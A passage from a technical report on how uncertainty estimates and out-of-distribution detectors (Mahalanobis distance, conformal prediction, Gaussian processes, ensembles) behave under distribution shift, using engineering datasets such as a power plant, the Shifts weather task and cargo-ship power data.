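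Many networks normalise their features in the last step, which evens out the variances of the components. In a test of this step, MaRS did worse on features taken after it than before it, whereas the other leading methods did better. This indirectly supports the idea that MaRS relies on differences in variance, though the step also changes other properties of the features.

The scanner and X-ray tests are covariate shifts, so the distance responds to a change in measurement conditions. Detecting such a change doesn't by itself show that a diagnosis would be worse.

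### Small eigenvalues from few samples

The score divides by λᵢ, which the developer has to estimate, so a small error in a small eigenvalue can change the score greatly. If the true variance is 0.02 and the estimate is 0.002, the component contributes ten times as much as it should.

A covariance matrix estimated from n samples has at most n − 1 nonzero eigenvalues. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2023) examines this limit in a language model that sorts requests to a digital assistant by what the user wants. The model has 768 features and was trained on five examples per class, 60 in total. At least 709 directions therefore have an estimated variance of zero, though the features do vary along most of them.

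Talur and colleagues separated the effect of feature quality from that of the covariance estimate by keeping the model trained on five examples per class and changing only the number of samples used for the covariance. The AUROC for detecting unfamiliar requests rose from 0.850 with 60 samples to 0.989 with about 30,000, close to the 0.998 of a model trained on the full dataset. The small training set had produced good enough features, and the main problem was the covariance estimate.

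Most of the improvement came by 400 samples, when the covariance matrix still had zero eigenvalues because there were fewer samples than the 768 feature dimensions. Good detection therefore doesn't require an exact inverse. When none exists, developers commonly use a pseudoinverse, which replaces 1/λᵢ with zero wherever λᵢ is zero. A shift along a zero-variance direction then adds nothing to the distance, even though the method is meant to magnify shifts along directions with small variance.

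Shrinkage avoids this by mixing the estimated matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α)Σ + α · (tr(Σ)/d) · I

The trace tr(Σ) is the sum of the eigenvalues, so tr(Σ)/d is their average. With α = 0.1, no eigenvalue can be smaller than a tenth of the average. Talur and colleagues used this setting throughout and obtained these AUROCs:

| Dataset | Samples for the covariance | Without shrinkage | With shrinkage |
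|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, three broad classes | 15 | 0.714 | 0.949 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 0.766 | 0.902 |
| ROSTD | 60 | 0.851 | 0.944 |
| CLINC150, 5 per class | 750 | 0.943 | 0.948 |
| CLINC150, 10 per class | 1,500 | 0.961 | 0.961 |

The distances can be inaccurate even when the AUROCs are equal at 1,500 samples. If 768 independent features all have a true variance of 1, random matrix theory predicts that the eigenvalues of their estimated covariance matrix will range from about 0.08 to 2.9. New inputs from the training distribution then have, on average, about twice the squared distance of the training inputs, so a threshold set on the training inputs would cause many false alarms. The developer can detect this particular error with held-out data and use the same data to reset the threshold.

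Shrinkage reduces sensitivity to shifts along directions with small but nonzero variance. In the condenser example, α = 0.1 raises the smaller eigenvalue from 0.02 to 0.118, and the distance of the hour that breaks the correlation falls from 10 standard deviations to about 4. Along an exactly constant direction, shrinkage instead makes the detector more sensitive than a pseudoinverse would. If the average variance is 1, a shift of 3 adds 9/0.1 = 90 to the squared distance with shrinkage and nothing with a pseudoinverse. The choice between the two methods therefore determines whether the detector responds to such a shift at all, and it cannot be checked against the training data.

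The Ledoit-Wolf method chooses α automatically by minimising the expected squared error of the estimate of the covariance matrix Σ. In the tests with five examples per class, it performed almost the same as α = 0.1. However, the Mahalanobis distance uses Σ⁻¹, so the best α for estimating Σ may not be the best for measuring distance along low-variance components.

Outliers cause the opposite error by making an estimated variance too large. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) points out that the distance can become less sensitive to unfamiliar inputs along directions with inflated variance. Suppose a mild spring has 1,000 hourly temperature records with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and a faulty sensor reports 85 °C in one of them. The estimated standard deviation rises to about 2.3 °C, and the 38 °C heatwave is then about 10 standard deviations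 from the mean instead of 46.

### Alarms on harmless variation

Even with a perfect covariance estimate, Mahalanobis distance, like leverage, does not depend on the target. Slavutsky and Blei's objection therefore applies here too: an input's distance from the training data is not the same as how difficult it is to predict.

*Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024) explicitly states the necessary assumption that the training data represent the process's normal operating variability. If they do, the leading components account for most normal variation, and the distance can reasonably rise steeply along the others. A power-plant record from a single mild spring violates this assumption, because the plant also normally runs in summer.

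The false alarms can begin well before a heatwave. Rippel and colleagues describe how to set a threshold from a chosen false-alarm rate, because d² follows a chi-squared distribution if the features are normally distributed. For the spring temperatures alone, which have a mean of 15 °C and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, a 1% rate gives limits of 13.7 and 16.3 °C, so a day at 17 °C would trigger an alarm. If output changes by 0.5 MW per degree, output on that day differs from that of an average spring day by only 1 MW, which is small compared with the 4 MW of ordinary error assumed earlier.

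Adding other components changes how far the temperature must move to trigger an alarm, but not how temperature affects the plant. With 512 components and the same false-alarm rate, a single component must typically move about nine standard deviations. The day at 17 °C, at four standard deviations, would usually not trigger an alarm, but the heatwave would.

A developer can reduce false alarms by using only the high-variance components, but Rippel and colleagues found that this also made defects harder to detect. With raw inputs, the developer can instead exclude only the variables that an expert knows to be harmless, such as the corner pixels of a digit, and keep others, such as air temperature. This is much harder with a network's features, because a component may combine the effects of temperature, sensor noise and several other variables.

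## Engineering predictions beyond the training range of temperature, speed and age

A distance from the training data can trigger an alarm, but it does not give an error in megawatts. An operator who schedules a plant's output needs an interval for the output itself. Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods that return such intervals on seven engineering datasets. In each dataset they chose one condition that could differ between training and use, and split the records along it:

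| Dataset | Target | Training records | Hard-shift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Compressive strength | Cured for up to 28 days | Cured for longer |
| Energy | Heating load of simulated buildings | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% |
| Power plant | Electrical output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% |
| Yacht | Hull resistance | Froude number (scaled speed) up to 0.35 | Above 0.35 |
| Naval | Decay of a gas-turbine compressor | Ship speeds up to 21 knots | 24 and 27 knots |
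| C-MAPSS | Remaining life of turbofan engines | Compressor fault | Compressor and fan faults |
| Air Quality | Carbon monoxide | Before 1 December 2004 | From that date on |

The random-split test uses the training side of the hard shift, with 70% of its records for training and 30% for testing, so both tests evaluate the same fitted model. In the soft shift, a record's chance of entering the training data falls as the shift variable rises. At the power plant, an hour of average temperature has a 50% chance of entering, and an hour one standard deviation warmer has an 18% chance. The remaining hours form the test set, so both sets cover the full temperature range, but the test set is warmer on average.

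Lawal and colleagues tuned every method on training records alone, as a developer would have to before deployment. They fitted several candidate settings on 80% of those records and scored them on the other 20%. They used the Winkler score, which for a 95% interval is the width plus 40 times the distance by which the target falls outside the interval. This score penalises both needlessly wide intervals and narrow ones that miss the target.

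### Intervals from past errors

Four of the 12 methods use conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from a model's past errors. In the split version, the developer fits a model on one part of the training data and computes its absolute errors on another part, the calibration set. With 99 calibration hours, the interval for a new hour is the prediction plus or minus the 95th smallest error. If the new hour comes from the same distribution as the calibration hours, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so the interval contains the target with 95% probability.

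This guarantee holds for any model, however poor. It requires only that the calibration and test examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A random split meets this condition, but a distribution shift breaks it.

In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) measured how covariate shift affects coverage, using 1,503 NASA records of aerofoil noise. Their nominal 90% prediction intervals contained 90.2% of targets in the ordinary test data, but 82.2% after they resampled the test data to favour some inputs over others.

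Their remedy is to weight each calibration error by w(x), the density of the test inputs at x divided by the density of the training inputs. Errors at inputs that are common in use then count for more. The new input x also has a share of the total weight,

w(x) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

which the method treats as an infinite error, because nobody has yet observed the target there. With the exact weights, coverage on the aerofoil data returned to 90.8%.

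If the new input's share exceeds 5%, no finite error reaches the 95% level, so the interval becomes infinite. Lawal and colleagues count this as abstention. The proof also requires the training distribution to cover every region where test inputs can fall, and the heatwave violates this condition.

### Random-split and shifted results

In the random-split test, all four conformal methods had coverage of at least 0.946 on every dataset. Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always return a finite interval had mean coverage between 0.40 and 0.75. The table gives averages over the seven datasets for ten of the methods. "Worst group" is the lowest coverage in any band of records, such as a range of humidity. Interval width is given as a fraction of the target's full range.

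| Method | Random split | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst group | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Mean-field Bayesian network | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| NGBoost (trees) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
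| Quantile forest (trees) | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Split conformal (trees) | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Conformal quantile regression (trees) | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformal (trees) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88, answered points only | 0.36 |

The averages combine two kinds of hard shift. On the five datasets where the test inputs lie beyond the training range, the 11 methods had an average coverage of 0.46. On C-MAPSS and Air Quality, where the inputs overlap but their relation to the target changes, average coverage was 0.81. Coverage tended to fall more where prediction error grew more, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across the 77 pairs of method and dataset.

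A Friedman test, which compares the methods' ranks across datasets, found no systematic difference in Winkler scores under the random split (p = 0.23), the soft shift (p = 0.24) or the hard shift (p = 0.63). With only seven datasets, the test has little power. Its results don't support choosing one method over another. They are also weak evidence for Lawal and colleagues' conclusion that the rankings disappear under hard shift, because the test didn't detect a ranking under the random split either.

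Even without a shift, a held-out set can be too similar to the training data. C-MAPSS has many records per engine. When Lawal and colleagues drew calibration records at random instead of setting aside whole engines, split conformal's coverage on new engines fell from 0.96 to 0.90 overall, and from 0.90 to 0.78 in the worst band of remaining life. Its intervals became about a quarter narrower. The training and calibration records came from the same engines, so properties that are constant within an engine but differ between engines hardly varied between the two sets.

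### Trees stop at the last threshold

A decision tree sorts records by a series of thresholds, such as an air temperature above 20 °C, and predicts from the training records that end up in the same group. Every input beyond the last threshold on a variable falls into the same group as the most extreme training records. Moving that variable further while the others stay fixed changes neither the prediction nor its interval.

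In the Energy dataset, heating load rises with glazing. In an illustration averaged over buildings, two tree-based methods predicted 22.8 kWh/m² at 40% glazing, the value they had learned at 25%, while the observed average was 25.4. Coverage on this dataset was between 0.02 and 0.04 for all tree-based methods that never abstain. Conformal calibration could not correct the intervals because it set their width using errors at 25% glazing or less, where the trees were accurate. In the Yacht dataset, where resistance rises steeply with speed, the tree-based methods' intervals contained none of the targets.

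Trees fail in the same way along a low-variance direction. If air temperature ran from 14 to 16 °C in training, every threshold on temperature lies in that range, and a tree treats 38 °C like 16 °C. If temperature was constant, the tree has no threshold on it. Standardising temperature makes no difference, because the thresholds move with the values. Trees therefore avoid the dependence on units that affects Bayesian linear models, but only because their uncertainty does not respond to the size of the shift.

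### Gaussian processes and their length scales

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs before any data arrive. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, here with a separate length scale ℓⱼ for each input:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−½ Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²/ℓⱼ²)

The parameter s is the standard deviation of the function's values before any data are observed. A length scale is roughly how far an input must move before the function can change substantially. When an input is many length scales from the training data, its covariances with the data are close to zero, so the data have almost no influence on the prediction. The prediction then returns to the training average, and its epistemic standard deviation returns to s.

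This behaviour explains why the Gaussian processes had the highest hard-shift coverage of the methods that always return a prediction, and also the widest intervals. On Naval, a Gaussian process with the RBF kernel covered every target value, but its intervals were 1.99 times as wide as the target's full range in the dataset, so using that range as the interval would also have covered every value at about half the width.

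Tuning instead selected Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions and have correlations that decay differently with distance. Coverage on Naval fell to 0.80 at a width of 1.39. Intervals wider than the range still missed a fifth of the targets, so many must have been badly centred. On Energy, the same change of kernel raised coverage from 0.08 to 0.48. For the conformal Gaussian process, the change lowered coverage on Naval from 1.00 to 0.54 and raised it on Energy from 0.25 to 0.72.

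The length scales matter as much as the kernel, and the training data can't determine the length scale of an input that never varied. Developers usually choose length scales by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training targets averaged over all functions. Suppose every training record has an air temperature of 15 °C. The temperature term in the kernel is then zero for every pair of records, so the temperature length scale has no effect on the marginal likelihood, and an optimiser leaves it at its starting value.

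The choice does affect the forecast at 38 °C. Raising the temperature from 15 °C to 38 °C multiplies the covariance with every training record by the same factor, ρ = exp(−23²/(2ℓ²)). If the model predicts an output m above the training average at 15 °C, with variance v, then at 38 °C, with all other readings unchanged, it predicts an output ρm above that average, with variance s² − ρ²(s² − v). The next table uses this formula with s = 20 MW and assumes that the output at 15 °C is known exactly.

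| Temperature length scale | Share of m that remains at 38 °C | Epistemic standard deviation at 38 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 0% | 20 MW |
| 20 °C | 52% | 17 MW |
| 100 °C | 97% | 4.5 MW |
| 1,000 °C | 100% | 0.5 MW |

All four rows fit the training data equally well.

A small amount of variation in an input doesn't help much in estimating its length scale. Over a narrow range, the function is nearly a straight line along the input, and the prior standard deviation of its slope is s/ℓ. In the two-input linear model from earlier in the report, the 100 training examples estimate the slope along x₂ with a standard error of 10. With s = 1, the expected spread of that estimate is 10.05 for a length scale of 1 and 10.0005 for a length scale of 10. These values are too close to tell apart, but at a shift of 3 the two length scales give epistemic standard deviations of 1.00 and 0.29. The data can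 rule out only very short length scales, which would make the function vary visibly within the training range.

Lawal and colleagues used a separate length scale for each input, whereas the kernel formula that van der Lende and colleagues give has a single length scale for all inputs. With a shared length scale, the inputs that varied in training determine the length scale for an input that hardly varied. This assumes that the target is equally sensitive to all inputs in the chosen units.

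### Ensembles rank their errors but understate them

Under hard shift, the deep ensemble's intervals tended to be wider where its errors were larger. The median rank correlation between interval width and absolute error across datasets was 0.65, compared with about 0 for split conformal, whose width is constant. But the ensemble's mean coverage was only 0.60. On Air Quality, its coverage was at least 0.93 on held-out hours from before December, then fell to between 0.77 and 0.84 in each month from December to March.

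A rank correlation, like AUROC, depends only on order, so it can be high even when every interval is too narrow. The scale of an ensemble's spread depends partly on its initial weights and optimiser settings.

Lawal and colleagues note that rescaling the intervals with labelled data from the new conditions could restore coverage, but leave open whether a factor fitted on training data would transfer. Their results suggest it would not. The ensemble's coverage was already 0.96 in the random-split test, so a factor fitted there would be close to 1 and would barely change the intervals.

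Ovadia, Nado and colleagues had found much the same for classifiers in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They studied temperature scaling, which divides a network's class scores by one number fitted on validation data. It gave good calibration on ordinary photographs, but the calibration error rose significantly as they corrupted the images more. In a test on online advertisements, they randomly replaced categories to imitate categories that appear and disappear over time, and temperature scaling gave worse probability forecasts than no scaling.

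Ovadia and colleagues found that deep ensembles did best on most of their measures, and that five members gave most of the benefit. On MNIST, however, mean-field variational inference was more robust. They warn that the ranking of methods on MNIST does not reflect the ranking on other datasets, which is a reason not to generalise from the earlier experiments on low-variance image components. None of their shifts, which included rotated digits, 16 kinds of image corruption and text from unfamiliar newsgroups, isolates a low-variance direction.

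### Abstention and its cost

Weighted conformal prediction was the only method that could abstain, and under hard shift it abstained on 85% of test points, averaged over the datasets. The table also shows how much the typical prediction error of the other 11 methods grew from the random split to the hard shift.

| Dataset | Growth in typical error | Abstention, soft shift | Abstention, hard shift | Coverage of answers, hard shift |
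|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 3.6 times | 26% | 97% | 0.67 |
| Energy | 5.6 times | 54% | 100% | – |
| Power plant | 1.4 times | 0% | 95% | 0.93 |
| Yacht | 70 times | 76% | 100% | – |
| Naval | 14 times | 0% | 100% | – |
| C-MAPSS | 1.4 times | 1% | 37% | 0.97 |
| Air Quality | 2 times | 0% | 68% | 0.95 |

Abstaining is appropriate on the first five datasets if the operator wants a guarantee, because the calibration errors contain no information about errors beyond the training range. On Yacht, abstaining also prevented useless forecasts.

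The drawback is clearest at the power plant, where the operator would get no finite interval for 95% of the hot hours, although typical errors in those hours were only 40% larger than usual. The weights depend only on the inputs, so the method abstains equally often whether the shift ruins the predictions or barely affects them. Abstaining also leaves the decision to someone else, and Lawal and colleagues recommend that operators plan for this with a conservative default, a human review or a new measurement.

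The method's few finite intervals were not always reliable. On Concrete, it gave about eight per run, and only 67% of them contained the true value. The true density ratio is infinite beyond the training range, but the classifier that Lawal and colleagues used to estimate it returns finite values, which can produce a finite interval where none is justified. On C-MAPSS and Air Quality, the finite intervals had good coverage, but this was not guaranteed, because weighting the inputs cannot correct for a change in the relation between inputs and target.

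Under soft shift, where the theory does apply, abstention instead occurs because the weights are unequal and a few calibration points dominate. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes this as a loss of reliability, since coverage varies more from one calibration set to another. A common measure of the effect is the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², which equals the number of points if all weights are equal. A 95% interval needs at least 19 equally weighted points to be finite, but the average effective sample size under soft shift was 12 on Energy and 7 on Yacht.

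More accurate weights would not solve this. Lawal and colleagues designed the soft shift on six datasets, so they could calculate the exact weights. The method abstained on 28% of points with exact weights and 26% with estimated ones. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which a small group of inputs is about 21 times as common in the test distribution as in training. By the 5% rule above, an input from that group gets an infinite 95% interval unless the calibration set has at least about 400 points.

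Low-variance directions make this problem severe because a small physical change along them greatly changes the input density. Suppose spring temperatures follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and the next month is 1 °C warmer with the same spread. The shift is δ = 2 training standard deviations, and the effective sample size is about n·exp(−δ²), which reduces 1,000 calibration hours to about 18. Roughly one hour in six would get an infinite interval, even if 1 °C changes the plant's output by only 0.5 MW.

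### Tuning gains that do not carry over

Lawal and colleagues compared each tuned model with the same method at its default settings. They then asked whether a larger gain on the validation records predicted a larger gain on the test set:

| | Random split | Soft shift | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between validation gain and test gain | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Share of runs in which tuning beat the defaults | 59% | 58% | 49% |

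Although the correlation was 0.04, some effects were large, in both directions. The kernel chosen for the conformal Gaussian process made its Winkler score 419% worse on Naval and 60% better on Energy. Validation records can show which kernel fits well inside the training range, but kernels that fit almost equally well there can behave very differently outside it. With default settings throughout, mean hard-shift coverage was still between 0.37 and 0.73, so tuning did not cause the overall failure.

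The correlations pool 280 runs, which are not independent because they include five seeds for each combination of method and dataset. A weak relation could exist under hard shift that seven datasets are too few to detect, but it would be of little use to a developer who has to choose one model.

### Truncated ranges and low-variance directions

None of the seven hard shifts moves the test inputs along a direction known to have low variance. Most of them cap the shift variable at some value in training, but the variable still varies widely below that cap, so the training data contain a trend that a model can extend.

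The simulated speeds in the Naval dataset run from 3 to 27 knots in steps of three, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Condition Based Maintenance of Naval Propulsion Plants* (2014). The seven training speeds have a mean of 12 knots and a standard deviation of 6, so the test speeds of 24 and 27 knots are only 2 and 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. Temperatures at the power plant range from 1.81 to 37.11 °C. If they were evenly spread, the hottest hour would be about 2.9 standard deviations from the training mean. By comparison, the heatwave after a mild spring was 46 standard deviations from the training mean.

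The training data for Energy, Concrete and Yacht also cover only part of an input's range. Glazing goes up to 25% in Energy, and curing age up to 28 days in Concrete. The Yacht data contain 308 experiments on 22 hull forms, an average of 14 per hull, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Yacht Hydrodynamics* (2013). Most of these experiments were at speeds low enough to be in the training set. Because glazing varied in the Energy training data, the deep ensemble had a trend to extend. It predicted 24.5 kWh/m² at 40% glazing, much closer to the observed 25.4 than the trees were. It would have had no such trend if every training building had 25% glazing.

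Naval may contain less obvious low-variance directions. Its 11,934 records are every combination of nine speeds, 51 levels of compressor decay and 26 levels of turbine decay. All 14 inputs therefore depend on only three numbers, and some combinations of the inputs probably vary very little. Compressor decay has the same distribution at every speed, so a model must estimate it from small deviations from the normal readings at that speed. At 24 knots, the normal readings change, and the test inputs could move far along the low-variance combinations. That might explain why errors grew 14-fold after a shift of about two standard deviations, but nobody has projected the shift onto the principal components to check.

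The Naval data originally included two constant environmental variables, inlet temperature and pressure, but Lawal and colleagues removed both columns, as OpenML did. Every simulated voyage took place in the same weather, so the data cannot show how any of the 12 methods would respond to different weather.

C-MAPSS has a similar gap, because all its engines ran under one operating condition in both training and test. Its shift is a fan fault that never occurred in training. The fan's condition is not an input, so the fault affects the model's inputs only through the sensor readings. In Air Quality, the shift variable is calendar time, which is not an input either, and the training data already covered spring, summer and autumn.

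The tree result applies equally to low-variance directions. The Gaussian-process result also applies but is worse, because the length scale is undetermined too. The networks' results are probably better here than they would be after training on a single season. A developer could run a closer test with the same power-plant data by training only on hours between 14 and 16 °C and testing on all the others against measured output. If temperatures were evenly spread, there would be about 540 training hours.

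### Five perturbations of tabular data

Van der Lende and colleagues instead perturbed the inputs artificially. They compared a deep ensemble with deep Gaussian processes, in which the outputs of one layer of Gaussian processes are the inputs of the next. A variant, the deep sigma point process, replaces random sampling between layers with a few learned points. The tasks were to predict a property of 45,730 protein structures from nine features, and to detect epileptic seizures in segments of brain recordings.

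Most of their five perturbations strongly affect low-variance directions, although none targets them. The table shows the effect of each perturbation on the invented pair of standardised inputs from the first section, air temperature and exhaust pressure, which have a correlation of 0.98. The severity is 0.4 on their scale from 0 to 0.8. The calculation assumes that the noise parameter is 1 and that permutation draws a separate replacement for each input.

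| Perturbation | Effect on each value | Variance along the sum | Variance along the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| Gaussian noise | Adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 | 2.14 | 0.18 |
| Masking | 40% chance of becoming 0, the training mean | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Scaling | Multiplies by 1.4 | 3.88 | 0.04 |
| Permutation | 40% chance of becoming another record's value | 1.35 | 0.65 |
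| Outliers | 40% chance of moving by 3 standard deviations | 5.58 | 3.62 |

Permutation is the closest to a test of broken correlations. It keeps each input's distribution but reduces the variance along the sum and raises it 32-fold along the difference. Scaling changes every direction by the same factor, so a constant combination of inputs stays constant.

Van der Lende and colleagues pool all five perturbations at each severity, so their results cannot show how any method responds to permutation alone. On the protein task, the ensemble's calibration error stayed near 0.11 at every severity. The deep sigma point process's error rose from 0.026 but was still the lowest at most severities. The paper's abstract credits the ensemble with superior robustness in calibration, which is true on this task only in the sense that its calibration changed less as severity increased.

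The perturbations keep the original targets, as in the MNIST noise test, so they resemble faulty sensors more than a change in the weather. A real heatwave changes the plant's output, but a faulty thermometer that reads 38 °C on a mild day does not.

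## Field data with changing weather, sea state and vegetation

Field data show what actually happened after the surroundings changed. However, several conditions usually change at once, and some may not be recorded.

The Shifts project collected field data of this kind about weather and cargo ships. The results here are the baselines released with the data in 2021 and 2022, so they don't rank current methods.

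### Weather stations in unfamiliar climates

In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) released 10 million records from the weather service of Yandex, a Russian technology company. One task is to predict air temperature at weather stations from 123 inputs, most of which come from existing forecasting models.

The training records run from September 2018 to 8 April 2019 and cover tropical, dry and mild temperate climates. The shifted test records run from 14 May to 8 July 2019 and cover snowy and polar climates. The 123 inputs don't include climate type or date, but they include the sun's elevation, snow depth and the usual temperature at each place, so the shift is clearly visible in them.

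Most of these inputs probably varied widely in the training data, which covered seven months and much of the world. Snow depth may be an exception, since deep snow is rare in the three training climates.

The main baseline was an ensemble of ten models that differed in their random seeds. Each model predicted a mean and a variance using decision trees built in sequence, with later trees correcting the errors of earlier ones. The ensemble's total variance combined these predicted variances with the members' disagreement.

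The ensemble's root mean squared error (RMSE) rose from 1.52 °C on familiar test records to 2.37 °C on shifted ones. To find the cause, Malinin and colleagues added the missing data to the training set:

| Training data | RMSE on shifted records |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.37 °C |
| With the missing climates | 2.26 °C |
| With the missing months | 2.16 °C |
| With both | 2.04 °C |

More than half the gap between familiar and shifted records remained after both additions. Temperatures at those stations are probably harder to forecast even for a model trained on similar records, so some of the increase in uncertainty should be aleatoric.

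### How R-AUC combines accuracy and uncertainty

Malinin and colleagues scored the models with R-AUC, the area under the error-retention curve. The curve plots the mean squared error over the whole test set against the share of forecasts kept, with true values replacing the forecasts that have the highest stated uncertainty. A smaller area is better.

For example, take four forecasts with squared errors of 9, 1, 1 and 1, and a second model whose four squared errors are all 1.5:

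| Model | Mean squared error | R-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal errors, largest error most uncertain | 3 | 0.75 |
| Unequal errors, largest error least uncertain | 3 | 2.25 |
| Equal errors, any order | 1.5 | 0.75 |

A model with useful uncertainty estimates can therefore get the same R-AUC as a more accurate model with useless ones. Like AUROC, R-AUC uses only the order of the uncertainties, so it cannot show whether intervals are wide enough.

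We can partly separate the two components by comparing R-AUC with its value when the uncertainties are in random order. In that case, the curve is on average a straight line, and R-AUC is half the mean squared error. The next table compares the published values with this baseline for the combined familiar and shifted weather records. The transformers in the table are neural networks adapted to tabular data.

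| Model | RMSE | R-AUC | R-AUC with random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree model | 2.16 °C | 2.32 | 2.33 |
| Ensemble of tree models | 2.00 °C | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Single transformer | 2.05 °C | 1.39 | 2.10 |
| Transformer with Monte Carlo dropout | 2.01 °C | 1.32 | 2.02 |
| Ensemble of transformers | 1.92 °C | 1.17 | 1.84 |

By this measure, the single tree model's predicted variance ranked its errors no better than chance. Using ten tree models reduced R-AUC by about 0.99, and roughly two thirds of that reduction came from better ranking rather than better forecasts.

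The tree ensemble's uncertainty tended to be higher on shifted records. Its total variance separated them from familiar records with an AUROC of 0.66, while disagreement between its members reached 0.78. But total variance was better at identifying forecasts with errors above 1 °C. This would make sense if many errors came from hard-to-predict weather rather than missing training data. These scores do not measure whether the uncertainty rose enough to match the larger errors.

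### Power consumption of a cargo ship

In the ship task, the model predicts the engine's shaft power, which determines fuel consumption. *Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos et al., 2022) uses measurements taken every minute on one merchant ship and splits them by true wind speed and time. The training records cover the 39.4 months after a dry-dock cleaning, with winds below 19 knots. The shifted test records are the most recent, with winds from 19 to 40 knots.

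The inputs include wave height, the time since the last cleaning and the wind relative to the moving ship, but not true wind speed. The time since cleaning is a proxy for fouling, the growth of marine organisms on the hull, which increases drag.

Neither wind nor time was nearly constant in training. I estimated the training wind distribution from the number of records in each wind band, assuming an even spread within each band. The mean was about 10 knots and the standard deviation about 5.7 knots, so the shifted winds are about 1.6 to 5.3 standard deviations from the mean. As in most of the engineering benchmark, the test uses values beyond a truncated training range.

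Malinin and colleagues compared four kinds of ensemble, each with ten models. The first used ordinary networks that differed only in their random seeds. The second used variational inference, which samples the weights, and the third used Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random neurons. The fourth used "symbolic" networks with known physics built in, such as the cubic relation between speed and power.

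In the table, an R-AUC of 100% means that the uncertainties order the errors no better than chance.

| Ensemble | RMSE, familiar (kW) | RMSE, shifted (kW) | R-AUC relative to random order, familiar | R-AUC relative to random order, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 1,264 | 1,928 | 56% | 75% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1,248 | 1,925 | 56% | 73% |
| Variational inference | 1,243 | 1,895 | 54% | 78% |
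| Symbolic networks | 1,393 | 2,341 | 66% | 82% |

Variational inference had the best R-AUC on the combined test set, which supports the paper's conclusion that it had the best overall balance. But its advantage came mostly from accuracy, since the first three ensembles all scored 71% or 72% on the combined set relative to random order. On shifted records alone, dropout had the best R-AUC, but its lead was smaller than the variation between individual models with different seeds.

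All four ensembles ranked their errors less accurately on shifted records than on familiar ones. The comparison is rough because the best possible score depends on how the errors are distributed.

The published scores also give indirect evidence about whether uncertainty rose with the wind. Because the familiar and shifted test sets are the same size, the combined R-AUC would be the average of the two separate values if uncertainty had the same distribution in both. For variational inference, the average is 9.11 and the combined value is 9.13, in units of 100,000 kW². If every shifted record had been assigned higher uncertainty than every familiar one, the combined value would have been about 8.4.

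Dropout and ordinary networks had combined values slightly worse than their averages, so there is no sign that the uncertainty of these three ensembles rose usefully in strong winds, even though their RMSE rose by about half. This may be because ships rarely go fast in severe weather. If the networks had learned that errors are smaller at low power, they would have predicted less noise for those hours. The symbolic networks' uncertainty probably did rise, since their combined value was 13.6 against an average of 14.5.

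### A simulated ship with no hidden conditions

Malinin and colleagues also created a synthetic version of the data, with almost the same inputs and the same division by wind and time. They calculated the power with a physics model and then added noise, so the inputs include everything that affects the simulated power except the noise.

The RMSE of the variational ensemble rose by only 3% from familiar to shifted records on the synthetic data, from 1,069 to 1,104 kW, compared with 52% on the real data. In the simulation, stronger wind and a longer time since cleaning were not enough to cause large errors.

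The difference most likely arises because the real data omit some relevant conditions. Malinin and colleagues name water temperature and salinity as missing conditions, and they chose wind speed partly as a proxy for unmeasured aspects of the sea state. Sensors may also have drifted. The comparison does not prove either explanation, because the physics model is simpler than a real ship and its trends may be easier to extrapolate.

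Another synthetic set, of about 2.5 million records, tests the effect of breaking the correlations between inputs. Each input varies independently and uniformly over a fixed range, so high speeds are as common in storms as in calm weather. The hull's depths below the waterline at the bow and stern also vary independently, between 8 and 15 metres, although the two are normally close on a loaded ship. These records therefore probably lie far out along some low-variance directions.

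The symbolic networks were the most accurate on this set, with an RMSE of 1,204 kW compared with 1,427 kW for the ordinary networks. The ordinary networks had the better R-AUC, 4.20 against 4.41, despite a 40% higher mean squared error. Their R-AUC was 41% of that for random order, much better than the 75% on the real shifted records. Their uncertainty estimates were more useful when the unusual conditions were visible in the inputs, although the two test sets also differ in other ways.

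### Environmental variables missing from the records

Suppose h is an environmental variable that nobody recorded, x contains the recorded inputs and y is the target. The relation available to the model is

p(y|x) = ∫ p(y|x, h) p(h|x) dh

If the distribution of h changes, p(y|x) changes too, even if the physics stays the same. A heatwave causes this concept shift for a power-plant model without an air-temperature input.

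No uncertainty estimate computed from x can respond to a change in h alone, whatever the prior, architecture or distance measure.

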